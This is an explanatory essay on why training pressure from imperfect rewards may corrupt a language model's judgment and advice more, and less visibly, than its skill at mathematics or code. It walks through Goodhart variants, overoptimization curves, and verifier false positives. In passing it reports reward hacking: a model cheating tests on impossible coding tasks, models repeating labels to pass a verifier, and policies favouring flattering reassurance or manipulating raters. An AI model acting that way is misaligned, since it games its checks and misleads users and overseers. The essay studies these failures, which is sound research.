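# Why judgment is more exposed to Goodhart effects than verifiable skills

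## Judgment, verifiable skills and the claim that compares them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once people start optimizing for it. It began as a remark about monetary policy. AI researchers now apply it to the training of language models, because developers reward outputs that score well on some measure of quality, and that measure rarely matches the quality they want. One claim is that the same amount of training pressure damages a model's judgment (its advice, its moral assessments, its weighing of evidence) more than its skill at mathematics or code, and that the damage to judgment is harder to notice.

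### Two examples

Competitions for school pupils set problems such as finding how many positive integers below 1,000 are multiples of neither 3 nor 5. Of the 999 candidates, 333 are multiples of 3, 199 are multiples of 5 and 66 are multiples of both, so 466 are multiples of at least one and the other 533 are multiples of neither. Anyone can check this by counting or by writing a three-line program. The number 533 is a ground truth, an answer that does not depend on who rates the output and that anyone can use to score it.

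In the other example, a woman asks a chatbot whether she should resign from a secure job with a pension to look after her father, who has Parkinson's disease, lives alone and is getting worse. Her savings, his wishes, a brother who lives nearby and her fear of regret all bear on the answer, and they support different choices. No program can determine the right answer, and thoughtful friends might well disagree about what she should do.

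Answering her question requires judgment, which means deciding well in particular cases where considerations conflict and no procedure settles the answer. Solving the counting problem takes a verifiable skill, meaning that an easy, repeatable check can mark its outputs right or wrong with few errors.

Both tasks have a target, the quality developers want training to improve, and a proxy, the measurable stand-in that training rewards. For the counting problem, the target is a correct solution and the natural proxy is whether the last line reads 533. A wrong solution may still end in 533 if the model guesses or makes two mistakes that cancel, but this rarely happens. For the woman's question, the target is sound advice. An obvious proxy is whether she likes the reply, but she may like it because it recommends what she had already half decided to do.

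Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They place tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may disagree and nobody can easily specify what makes an output good. Fuzziness alone causes little trouble. For example, few people could write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether it does. Problems arise with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Whether everyday advice belongs in that class is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of advice.

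The line between judgment and verifiable skills also separates parts of a task more than it separates whole subjects. A mathematician uses judgment to choose which conjecture to work on. Bowkis and colleagues observe that even research work that seems clear-cut, such as automated testing of a model for bad behavior, involves many judgment calls about what to look for and how to read the results. And the woman's question has parts that can be checked, such as what resigning would do to her pension or whether her employer offers unpaid leave.

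### Wisdom as strategy and wisdom as intuition

Psychologists have studied good judgment largely under the name of wisdom. Drawing on their work, *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques can't solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves conflicting values with no common scale, because the choice will change what the chooser wants, or because nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. The woman's question is plausibly intractable in all three ways. Her father's comfort and her pension have no common unit, a few years of caring may change what she wants from work, and nobody can predict the course of the illness.

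People meet such problems with what Johnson and colleagues call object-level strategies: rules of thumb, stories about how things might go, formal tools such as risk scores. The strategies conflict. "Put family first" points one way for the woman and "never give up a secure income" points the other. Wisdom therefore needs a second layer, metacognition, by which a person manages her own thinking. It seeks out missing information, chooses between strategies that disagree, and catches a strategy that has produced something absurd. The particular kind of metacognition that matters most for wisdom, on this account, is *perspectival metacognition*, a cluster of four skills on which the main psychological models converge:

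- Context-sensitivity: seeing what sets this case apart from others that resemble it, such as the brother who lives nearby.
- Intellectual humility: knowing what one does not know, here including how the father himself feels about the plan.
- Interest-balancing: weighing her interests, her father's and other people's, over the short and the long term.
- Perspective-integration: coordinating views of the situation that do not fit neatly together.

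Johnson and colleagues contrast these skills with the metacognition that helps on well-structured tasks, such as rechecking one's reasoning. Rechecking the 333, the 199 and the 66 is an example, and that task has a right answer. People use perspectival metacognition to get a clearer understanding of a situation that several of them see differently.

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, a prize-winning entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, takes a rival view and defines wisdom as "the ability to intuitively form good views about important topics". It compares wisdom to the network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that picks out promising moves at a glance while a separate search works through the continuations. A person can easily state an intuition ("he seems suspicious") but can hardly justify it, and the reasons they give afterwards are often not the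 ones that led to it. The essay concludes that developers should for now prefer a "Peter Singer AI", which reasons in steps that people can check, to a "Dalai Lama AI", which is full of insights that people must take on faith.

This dispute is partly about words, since Johnson and colleagues also count intuition among the object-level strategies and use "wisdom" to mean managing those strategies well. But the difference matters for training. If wisdom is a set of strategies, a rater can look for signs of them in a model's reasoning, though a model may also learn to produce the signs. If wisdom is intuition, the rater sees only the verdict and must either trust it or wait for the outcome. In both cases, a reward computed from the final output is weak evidence of wisdom. Training typically scores outputs but not the reasoning behind them, so, as Johnson and colleagues put it, "an output may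 please a human judge for the wrong reasons".

Judgment also has to be regulated as conditions change, and this shows up only over time. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) separates this regulation from capability, the power to attain objectives, and from judgment about which available actions are defensible. Suppose the woman returns with news that her father's doctors expect a rapid decline. Good advice may now have to change. But if she returns with no news and only insists harder that she wants to resign, a model that changes its advice is showing agreeableness. Piran therefore treats agreement with a user as poor evidence of sound judgment, and allows that one scenario may have several admissible answers. The measuring instrument built on these ideas is still a proposal, and nobody yet knows whether its scores predict how real decisions turn out.

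### Where Goodhart's law comes from

Charles Goodhart, a British economist and longtime adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in a paper on British monetary management that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in the volumes from its July 1975 conference on monetary economics in Sydney. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities.

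Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the idea with wedding rings. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. If a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples marry without rings or have children without marrying, and ring sales stop predicting weddings and births. The correlation was real, but it depended on circumstances that the policy changed.

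A Goodhart effect is the weakening or reversal of the link between a proxy and its target when someone optimizes the proxy, which in machine learning happens through the optimization process. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, says that optimization amplifies slight differences between the stated goal and the real one. This can happen without any deliberate deception by the model. Bowkis and colleagues expect serious undetected errors even when they assume no deliberate sabotage.

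### How reward trains a model

Developers begin with a language model that can already write fluent text, which they call the policy once training by reward starts. The policy receives a prompt and writes one or more answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. This cycle repeats many times. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the reward as a proxy for ground-truth answers. In the simplest arrangement, the reward is a single number given at the end of the whole response. The algorithm has no other information about the response's quality, so it cannot tell whether a high score was deserved.

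The main methods differ in where the number comes from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from a verifier, a program that checks the output, such as an answer matcher, a test suite for code or a proof checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable domains. Its formula for the method, turned round so that training maximizes it, is

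$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the policy's answer and $y^*$ is the known correct answer, so for the counting problem the first term is the average rate at which the policy answers 533. The second term is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs of the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The formula can't be applied to the woman's question, because that question has no $y^*$.

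Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fills the gap with people's preferences. Raters say which answers they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs. Developers can also use an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to score another model's outputs. LLM judges cut the cost of human labeling, but Pan and colleagues note that AI raters tend to favor their own outputs and to be swayed by the order of the answers. To make the judging more definite, developers often supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. A rubric for the woman's question might include "asks about her finances" and "mentions unpaid leave".

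Practitioners have good reasons to prefer a verifier when one is available. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that a program returns the same score every time and uses almost no resources, that a policy finds exploitable flaws more easily in a learned reward model, and that developers can work out what behavior a known computation encourages. It advises making tasks verifiable whenever possible, but acknowledges that this is mostly not possible for open-ended helpfulness.

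Every one of these rewards can go wrong through reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve the target. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls. The cause is false positives, which are bad outputs that the verifier, judge or rater accepts as good. Detecting the pattern requires a second measure of quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three leading AI models that took no part in the training. An evaluator in this role, stronger than the one supplying the reward and standing in for the target, is called a gold judge. When the rubric left out important ways of failing, judges that followed it preferred the trained policy, while judges working without it preferred the model from before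 training. A gold judge is also a proxy, so its quality limits the experiments that rely on it.

### Exposure

Exposure is how far a given amount of optimization can separate a proxy from its target, and how likely the separation is to go unnoticed. The two do not always go together. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Coding is plainly open to reward hacking, but Anthropic was able to detect the cheating and measure how often it happened.

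A skill can be slow to improve without being exposed to Goodhart effects. A model that never completes a difficult proof earns zero on every attempt, so training has nothing to reinforce and the skill neither improves nor gets corrupted. Advice may be exposed even when it seems to improve quickly. Approval ratings for replies to people like the woman could rise within a few rounds of training, but the rise wouldn't show that the advice was better if pleasing her had begun to diverge from advising her well.

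Exposure is also distinct from the harm that errors do. A bug in an insulin pump's software can kill, yet thorough testing may keep the proxy close to the target. Recommending novels endangers nobody, but a model that learns to recommend whatever readers rate highly on the first evening could drift far from good literary judgment before anyone objected. High stakes make exposure matter more but don't create it. Exposure depends on the task and the reward together, not on the subject as such, so changing how developers score the woman's advice would change how exposed that advice is.

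### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the case for the comparison runs as follows.

1. Optimization raises the reward's errors along with its hits. Training reinforces an answer that scores well by mistake just as it reinforces one that scores well on merit.
2. The damage depends on how large the errors are and how easily the policy can reach them, and on whether people can find and repair them. Even in a very simple model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives either a weak or a strong version of the law, according to how the gap between measure and goal is distributed.
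3. In mathematics and code, verifiers keep the errors few and findable.
4. Judgment has four features that enlarge the errors or hide them: it often has no ground truth; feedback on it comes late or never; the raters may themselves judge less well than the level that training aims for; and people disagree about what good judgment is.
5. So equal optimization pressure corrupts judgment more than it corrupts verifiable skills, and less visibly.

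Bowkis and colleagues make the closest published argument. They reason that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. But they compare AI systems doing safety research with human researchers doing the same work. Extending their argument to compare advice with arithmetic needs separate support.

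"Equal pressure" is also hard to establish across skills. KL divergence measures how far each policy has moved from its starting model, but the same divergence may not mean the same thing in a proof as in a letter of advice. The conclusion is also only a tendency, since a carelessly written test suite could leave a coding skill more exposed than a well-supervised kind of advice.

Each step could be false or only partly true. The following sections test the steps in order. They start with the mathematics behind the first two, then cover how verifiers have performed in practice, and then take the four features of judgment one at a time.

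## How selecting on a proxy loses the target

The simplest way to optimize against a reward is to have the policy write $n$ answers to one question and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-$n$ sampling. Most of the arithmetic below uses it because it is easier to work through on paper than reinforcement learning.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and acts on a metric instead. It distinguishes four ways the metric can diverge from the goal. Here the regulator is a developer training a model to advise people like the woman with the ailing father.

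A *regressional* effect comes from noise. In the simplest case, the metric equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for the metric also selects for the error. The top-scoring reply in a large batch is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score. For example, it may have mentioned a worry that the rater happened to share. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact metric can avoid this effect.

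An *extremal* effect appears when selection pushes outputs into a range where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Among ordinary replies, longer ones may well be better because they cover more of the woman's situation. A reward model that learns to prefer length from such replies will also favor a 4,000-word reply that she never finishes. Here the learned rule was a simplification that worked for replies of ordinary length. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

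A *causal* effect arises because the developer's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. Suppose human advisers who mention pension rules tend to give better advice, because they mention the rules as a result of studying the case. If the developer rewards the mention, the model learns to mention pension rules whether or not it has worked out what they mean for this woman, so its score rises without its advice improving.

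An *adversarial* effect needs a second party with aims of its own. A firm that earns commission on pension transfers could recruit people to give top ratings to replies that recommend a transfer. Manheim and Garrabrant also include the "cobra effect" in this class, named after a supposed British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A policy that could deliberately manipulate its raters would belong here too.

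The four kinds often occur together, but some are harder to deal with than others. *Embedded Agency* describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayesian reasoning appears to correct for it, and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because behavior changes sharply as optimization increases.

### Noise alone

Suppose the true quality $V$ of the policy's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The rater's score is $U = V + X$, where the rater's error $X$ is independent of $V$ and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. A developer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

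The scores have standard deviation $\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error then share that height in proportion to their variances, a result that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove for this kind of model. So the chosen answer has, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{3.24}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X] = \frac{3.24\,s^2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

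| Rater error $s$ | Score of the chosen answer | True quality | Flattering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Selecting with a fairly accurate rater ($s = 0.5$) gets most of the available quality. Selecting with a poor one ($s = 2$) gets less than half, and four-fifths of the winning score is error. The winning score is also higher with the poor rater, so a developer who looked only at the scores would think the poor rater had produced the better result.

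Even so, quality rises in both cases. With $s = 2$, the best of 10 answers has an average quality of 0.69 and the best of 1,000 has 1.45, against 0 for an answer picked at random. Noise of this kind makes optimization wasteful and the results look better than they are, but more optimization never lowers the average quality of the chosen answer.

The Bayesian remedy is to shrink each score toward the average. With $s = 2$, a score of 7.25 becomes $7.25 \times 0.2 = 1.45$, which is the answer's expected true quality. But shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, so the developer still picks the same answer, only with a more accurate estimate of its quality. The correction changes the choice only if raters are less reliable about some kinds of answer than others. It also requires knowing $s$, which means comparing scores with true quality on at least a sample of answers.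 That is easy for the counting problem in the last section, but for the woman's question it isn't clear what to compare the scores with.

### What makes quality fall

If the rater's error is independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any cutoff. However noisy the rater is, selecting by score can therefore lower average quality only if the error depends on quality.

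The dependence can be subtle, as in a case from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) where raters are unbiased at every level of quality. Quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as before. Raters judge very good and very bad answers perfectly, but their errors on mediocre answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, have standard deviation 2. Average quality is about 0.74 among answers that score above 1, but only about 0.34 among those that score above 3, because a score that high is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error in its favor than from an excellent one. The paper gives the limit under ever stricter cutoffs as 0, but the calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre band. The paper's point still holds, because past a modest cutoff stricter selection makes the answers worse for a while, and average quality never rises above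 the mediocre band. Advice could plausibly work this way if raters recognize very good and very bad advice but are swayed by presentation in between.

Competition for a fixed resource can also create dependence. Suppose a reply has room for 300 words. A unit of careful analysis takes 200 words and a unit of reassurance takes 100. Only analysis makes the advice better, but raters give one point for a unit of either. A policy that starts from an empty reply can raise its score by adding one unit of each, which fills the reply and gives a score of 2 and a true quality of 1. It can then raise its score again by replacing the analysis with two more units of reassurance. Training that follows the score therefore ends with three units of reassurance and no analysis, for a score of 3 and a true quality of 0.

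Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is the general mechanism in a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The lists for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so each reward function can be treated as a direction, and the mismatch between proxy and target is the angle between their directions.

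Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between proxy and target is less than 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the solid, both rise at first. When the policy reaches a face, it slides along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the target. In the 300-word example, the face is the word limit, and the angle between what raters reward and what helps is 45 degrees. If raters valued a unit of analysis more than twice as highly as a unit of reassurance, the angle would be below about 27 degrees. Replacing analysis with reassurance would then no longer raise the proxy, and training would fill the page with analysis. A small change in the proxy can therefore reverse the result if it moves the angle across that threshold.

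The account also explains why true reward tends to fall late in training. The path turns at each new face and meets later faces more nearly head-on, which makes a loss of true reward more likely. Karwowski and colleagues measured how often true reward rose and then fell in small simulated worlds (grids, cliffs, random networks of states, trees) with randomly drawn pairs of target and proxy. It did so in 19.3% of the experiments. That is common enough to worry about, but the figure depends on how they drew the rewards and doesn't directly apply to language models.

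They also derive a rule for when to stop. A developer who knows an upper bound on the angle can halt training just before any target within that angle could start to lose. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than the assumed bound, the result can be as bad as with no rule. They suggest estimating the angle from an expensive evaluation of the true reward, such as expert judgment. This works only where expert judgment is close to the truth.

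### Curves from language models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this rise and fall in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized GPT-3-era policies against the proxies and tracked the scores the gold model gave their answers.

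To put the amount of optimization on one scale they used KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ sampling it has an exact formula,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and the result is in units called nats. The best of 1,000 answers costs about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Divergence grows so slowly with $n$ because best-of-$n$ only ever chooses among things the model would have written anyway. Writing $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for the distance travelled, and $R$ for the gain in gold score over the starting policy, they fitted

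$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly further optimization lowers it. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$.

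They interpret $\alpha$ as reflecting regressional effects and $\beta$ as reflecting mostly extremal ones. Noise alone could not have produced the decline, for the reason given above. Larger proxy models had smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same as a smaller policy's.

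Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement and the same damage, so they warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization across methods. This strengthens the earlier doubt about whether equal KL means equal optimization pressure on advice and on arithmetic.

The experiment also leaves out the gap that matters most for judgment, between what the labeler thinks is good advice and what is good advice. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves show what happens when a proxy imperfectly copies its labeler. A mistaken labeler adds a further loss, and Gao and colleagues describe the absence of this source of overoptimization as the main limitation of their work.

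Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied something the 2022 curves lacked, a clear account of how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory treats answers as draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ pairwise comparisons to learn from and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

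$$\sigma\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Whichever is smaller sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons gains nothing reliable from a large KL budget and risks a decline by using it. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling them justifies only about 0.7 nats more. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data over that range. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label answers to 1,000 prompts, then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each proxy, they took the peak gold score over values of $n$ up to 8,192. With clean labels, the square-root-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained roughly 95% to 96%.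 A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply. Nobody has yet tested the law with human raters or by training a policy.

The noise in these experiments was random, so it averages out as comparisons accumulate, but a bias that all raters share does not. If every rater prefers reassurance to analysis, the improvement the formula describes as $M$ grows brings the proxy closer to the raters' preference and no closer to good advice.

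### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers hope that the KL penalty will keep the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up the penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Kwa and colleagues found that whether such a penalty can be relied on at all depends on how heavy the tails of the reward model's error are.

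A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes true quality grow without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high reward, almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true quality than that model, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

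Suppose the probability that a reply's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$, so that errors above 100,000 occur once in $10^{15}$ replies. A policy that produces such a reply once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves normally raises its average reward by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original model is roughly the new frequency times the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, or $0.0001 \times \log(10^{11})$, about 0.0025 nats. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same gain would require more than 112 nats. The KL penalty is small because 9,999 replies out of 10,000 are exactly what the original model would have written, which also means they are no better than before.

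Selecting by score fails in a similar way. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, and the two are independent, the highest scorers have only average quality, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. Any gain from moderate selection therefore disappears when selection is extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* similarly distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. It finds that Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is long-tailed.

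Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences with each model and, with the larger one, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked close to normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original policy for a reward gain of less than 0.03, so it did not offer a large gain for little divergence. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it cannot rule out rare extreme errors.

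Light tails make the decline that Gao and colleagues measured harder to explain, since light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so that the features that wrongly raise the reward model's score also make the answer worse. Flattery that displaces analysis would be an example. For current systems, this makes dependence a more pressing concern than heavy tails, though their evidence for it is indirect.

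Capping the reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, since a bounded error has no tail. Verifiers that return only 0 or 1, star ratings and rubric scores are already capped. But a cap can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading program whose capped reward would give it no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. A cap also doesn't prevent a verifier from passing bad answers.

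### Pass or fail

When the reward is pass or fail, two numbers describe most of the problem. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers that are right, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass anyway, the false positive rate. Assume for simplicity that every right answer passes. Then wrong answers make up this share of all passes:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{p + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a policy gets 30% of its answers right, and a checker accepts all the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 300 right ones and 7 wrong ones, so about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. A lenient checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers would let in 210 of them, or about 41% of the accepted answers. Training treats all accepted answers alike, so with the lenient checker it reinforces many wrong answers.

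If the policy is given much harder tasks, on which it is right only 1% of the time, the strict checker passes 10 right answers and about 10 wrong ones. About half of what training reinforces is then wrong, although the checker is as good as before. Wrong passes outnumber right ones whenever $f$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$, so a checker that is excellent for tasks the policy often gets right can be useless for tasks it rarely does. This matters for verifiable skills too, because developers who want a model to learn something new must train it on problems it usually fails.

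Whether repeated checking helps depends on why wrong answers pass. If a rater accepts 30% of bad answers through momentary inattention, adding a second independent rater means both accept only 9%, and the wrong share of passes falls from 41% to about 17%. If all raters miss the same flaw, adding a second doesn't help. $f$ can also rise during training. A wrong answer that passes reliably gets reinforced every time it appears, and if it is easier to learn than the right answer, the policy will produce it more often.

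### Which quantities have to differ

The same formulas apply to judgment and code. They would predict more damage to code than to advice if the test suite were bad and the panel of advisers excellent. Judgment loses more under the same selection only if the proxy's error is larger relative to the real differences in quality between answers, or if raters accept more bad answers than verifiers do. Comparing raters with verifiers is fair only on tasks where the policy succeeds about equally often, because otherwise a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference between kinds of skill.

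Larger error is enough to make training on judgment less efficient, but not to make judgment worse. Judgment gets worse only if whatever wins undeserved approval also crowds out or replaces what makes advice good. This can also happen with verifiable skills, as when an answer that cheats a test suite replaces a working program. The claim that judgment is more exposed therefore requires evidence that replies which please without helping are more common than cheats in proofs or programs, easier for the policy to reach, or harder to rule out by improving the reward.

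The claim that damage to judgment is less visible depends on whether anyone can estimate these quantities. Shrinking scores properly requires knowing the size of the error, and stopping in time requires a bound on the angle. A developer can measure the false positive rate of a test suite by running programs known to be broken and counting how many pass. Doing the same for advice requires replies known to be bad, and people would have to agree on which those are.

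## What verifiers do in mathematics and code, and how they are cheated

### One training step on the counting problem

To train a policy with RLVR on the counting problem about multiples of 3 and 5 below 1,000, a developer has it write, say, eight solutions. The verifier reads the last line of each and returns 1 if the answer is 533 and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of the eight pass.

Many developers then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Here the average is 3/8, or 0.375, so a passing solution gets an advantage of 0.625 and a failing one gets −0.375. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses these differences directly, while standard GRPO also divides them by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes passing solutions slightly more likely and failing ones slightly less likely. If all eight had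 passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

Because the verifier checks only the last line, training gives all three passing solutions the same advantage. Two of them might subtract the multiples correctly. The third might calculate 999 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 532.8, because two-thirds of numbers are not multiples of 3 and four-fifths are not multiples of 5, and round to 533. This method only estimates the count, and its answer happens to be right here. For the integers below 1,008, it gives 537, but the correct count is 538.

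*Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites a real case of this. The task was to work out the rule behind a set of labeled examples, but the trained models often gave no rule and repeated each example's label instead. The verifier accepted these answers because it checked only whether the labels were correct.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check. Other tasks go the opposite way. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet in a sentence that would take years to test. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

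- Objective truth: everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
- Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The counting problem meets the first four but not the fifth, since an answer is either 533 or not. Wei points out, however, that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces a continuous score. He also stresses that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or test cases in advance. They only have to do this once, and each check then takes little effort.

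The woman's question about whether to resign and care for her father fails the first condition. But an LLM judge can score replies to it in seconds, by the thousand, on a scale of 1 to 100, so the question meets three of the five conditions. The fourth, low noise, remains in doubt. Speed, scale and fine-grained scoring let a developer optimize heavily for the score, whether or not it tracks the quality of the advice. Verifier's law is therefore mainly about how fast a skill improves. Of the five conditions, low noise bears most directly on exposure to Goodhart effects.

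As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This evidence therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that are easy to verify, and it can't show how quickly AI improves at the others, which the law also covers.

### Why a fixed check limits drift

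A policy gains nothing from presenting a wrong number well. However confidently it defends 531, the comparison with 533 returns 0. A warm, confident reply might well sway the woman, though, and if her rating were the reward, training would reinforce whatever swayed her.

Developers can also rerun a verifier on old outputs, which makes its errors easier to repair. Someone who notices the rounding shortcut can reproduce the undeserved pass, add the question about integers below 1,008, and confirm that the shortcut now fails. They can then rerun thousands of stored solutions to see how many used it. A human rater who gave a bad reply top marks last month might not do so again, so the developer can't easily tell what went wrong, and re-rating thousands of old replies by hand is expensive.

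Proof checkers have the further advantage that a more capable policy can't make an invalid step valid. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small trusted program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. A more capable policy can find longer and cleverer proofs, but to get a false result accepted it would still need a bug in the checker, an unsound assumption or a theorem whose formal statement doesn't mean what people think. Human reviewers become less reliable if the policy's wrong arguments grow more convincing as it improves.

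Test suites have only part of this protection. The tests stay the same, but a more capable policy may be better at finding what they omit. Their stability can even help a policy cheat, because a trick that gets past a fixed test suite keeps working, while a trick that works on one rater may fail on the next.

### What each check leaves unmeasured

A formal proof is the strongest of the usual checks. It establishes that the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions, but not that the formal statement matches the question someone wanted answered or that the result matters. An author can also add assumptions or leave gaps marked as unfinished, though a reader can use Lean to list both.

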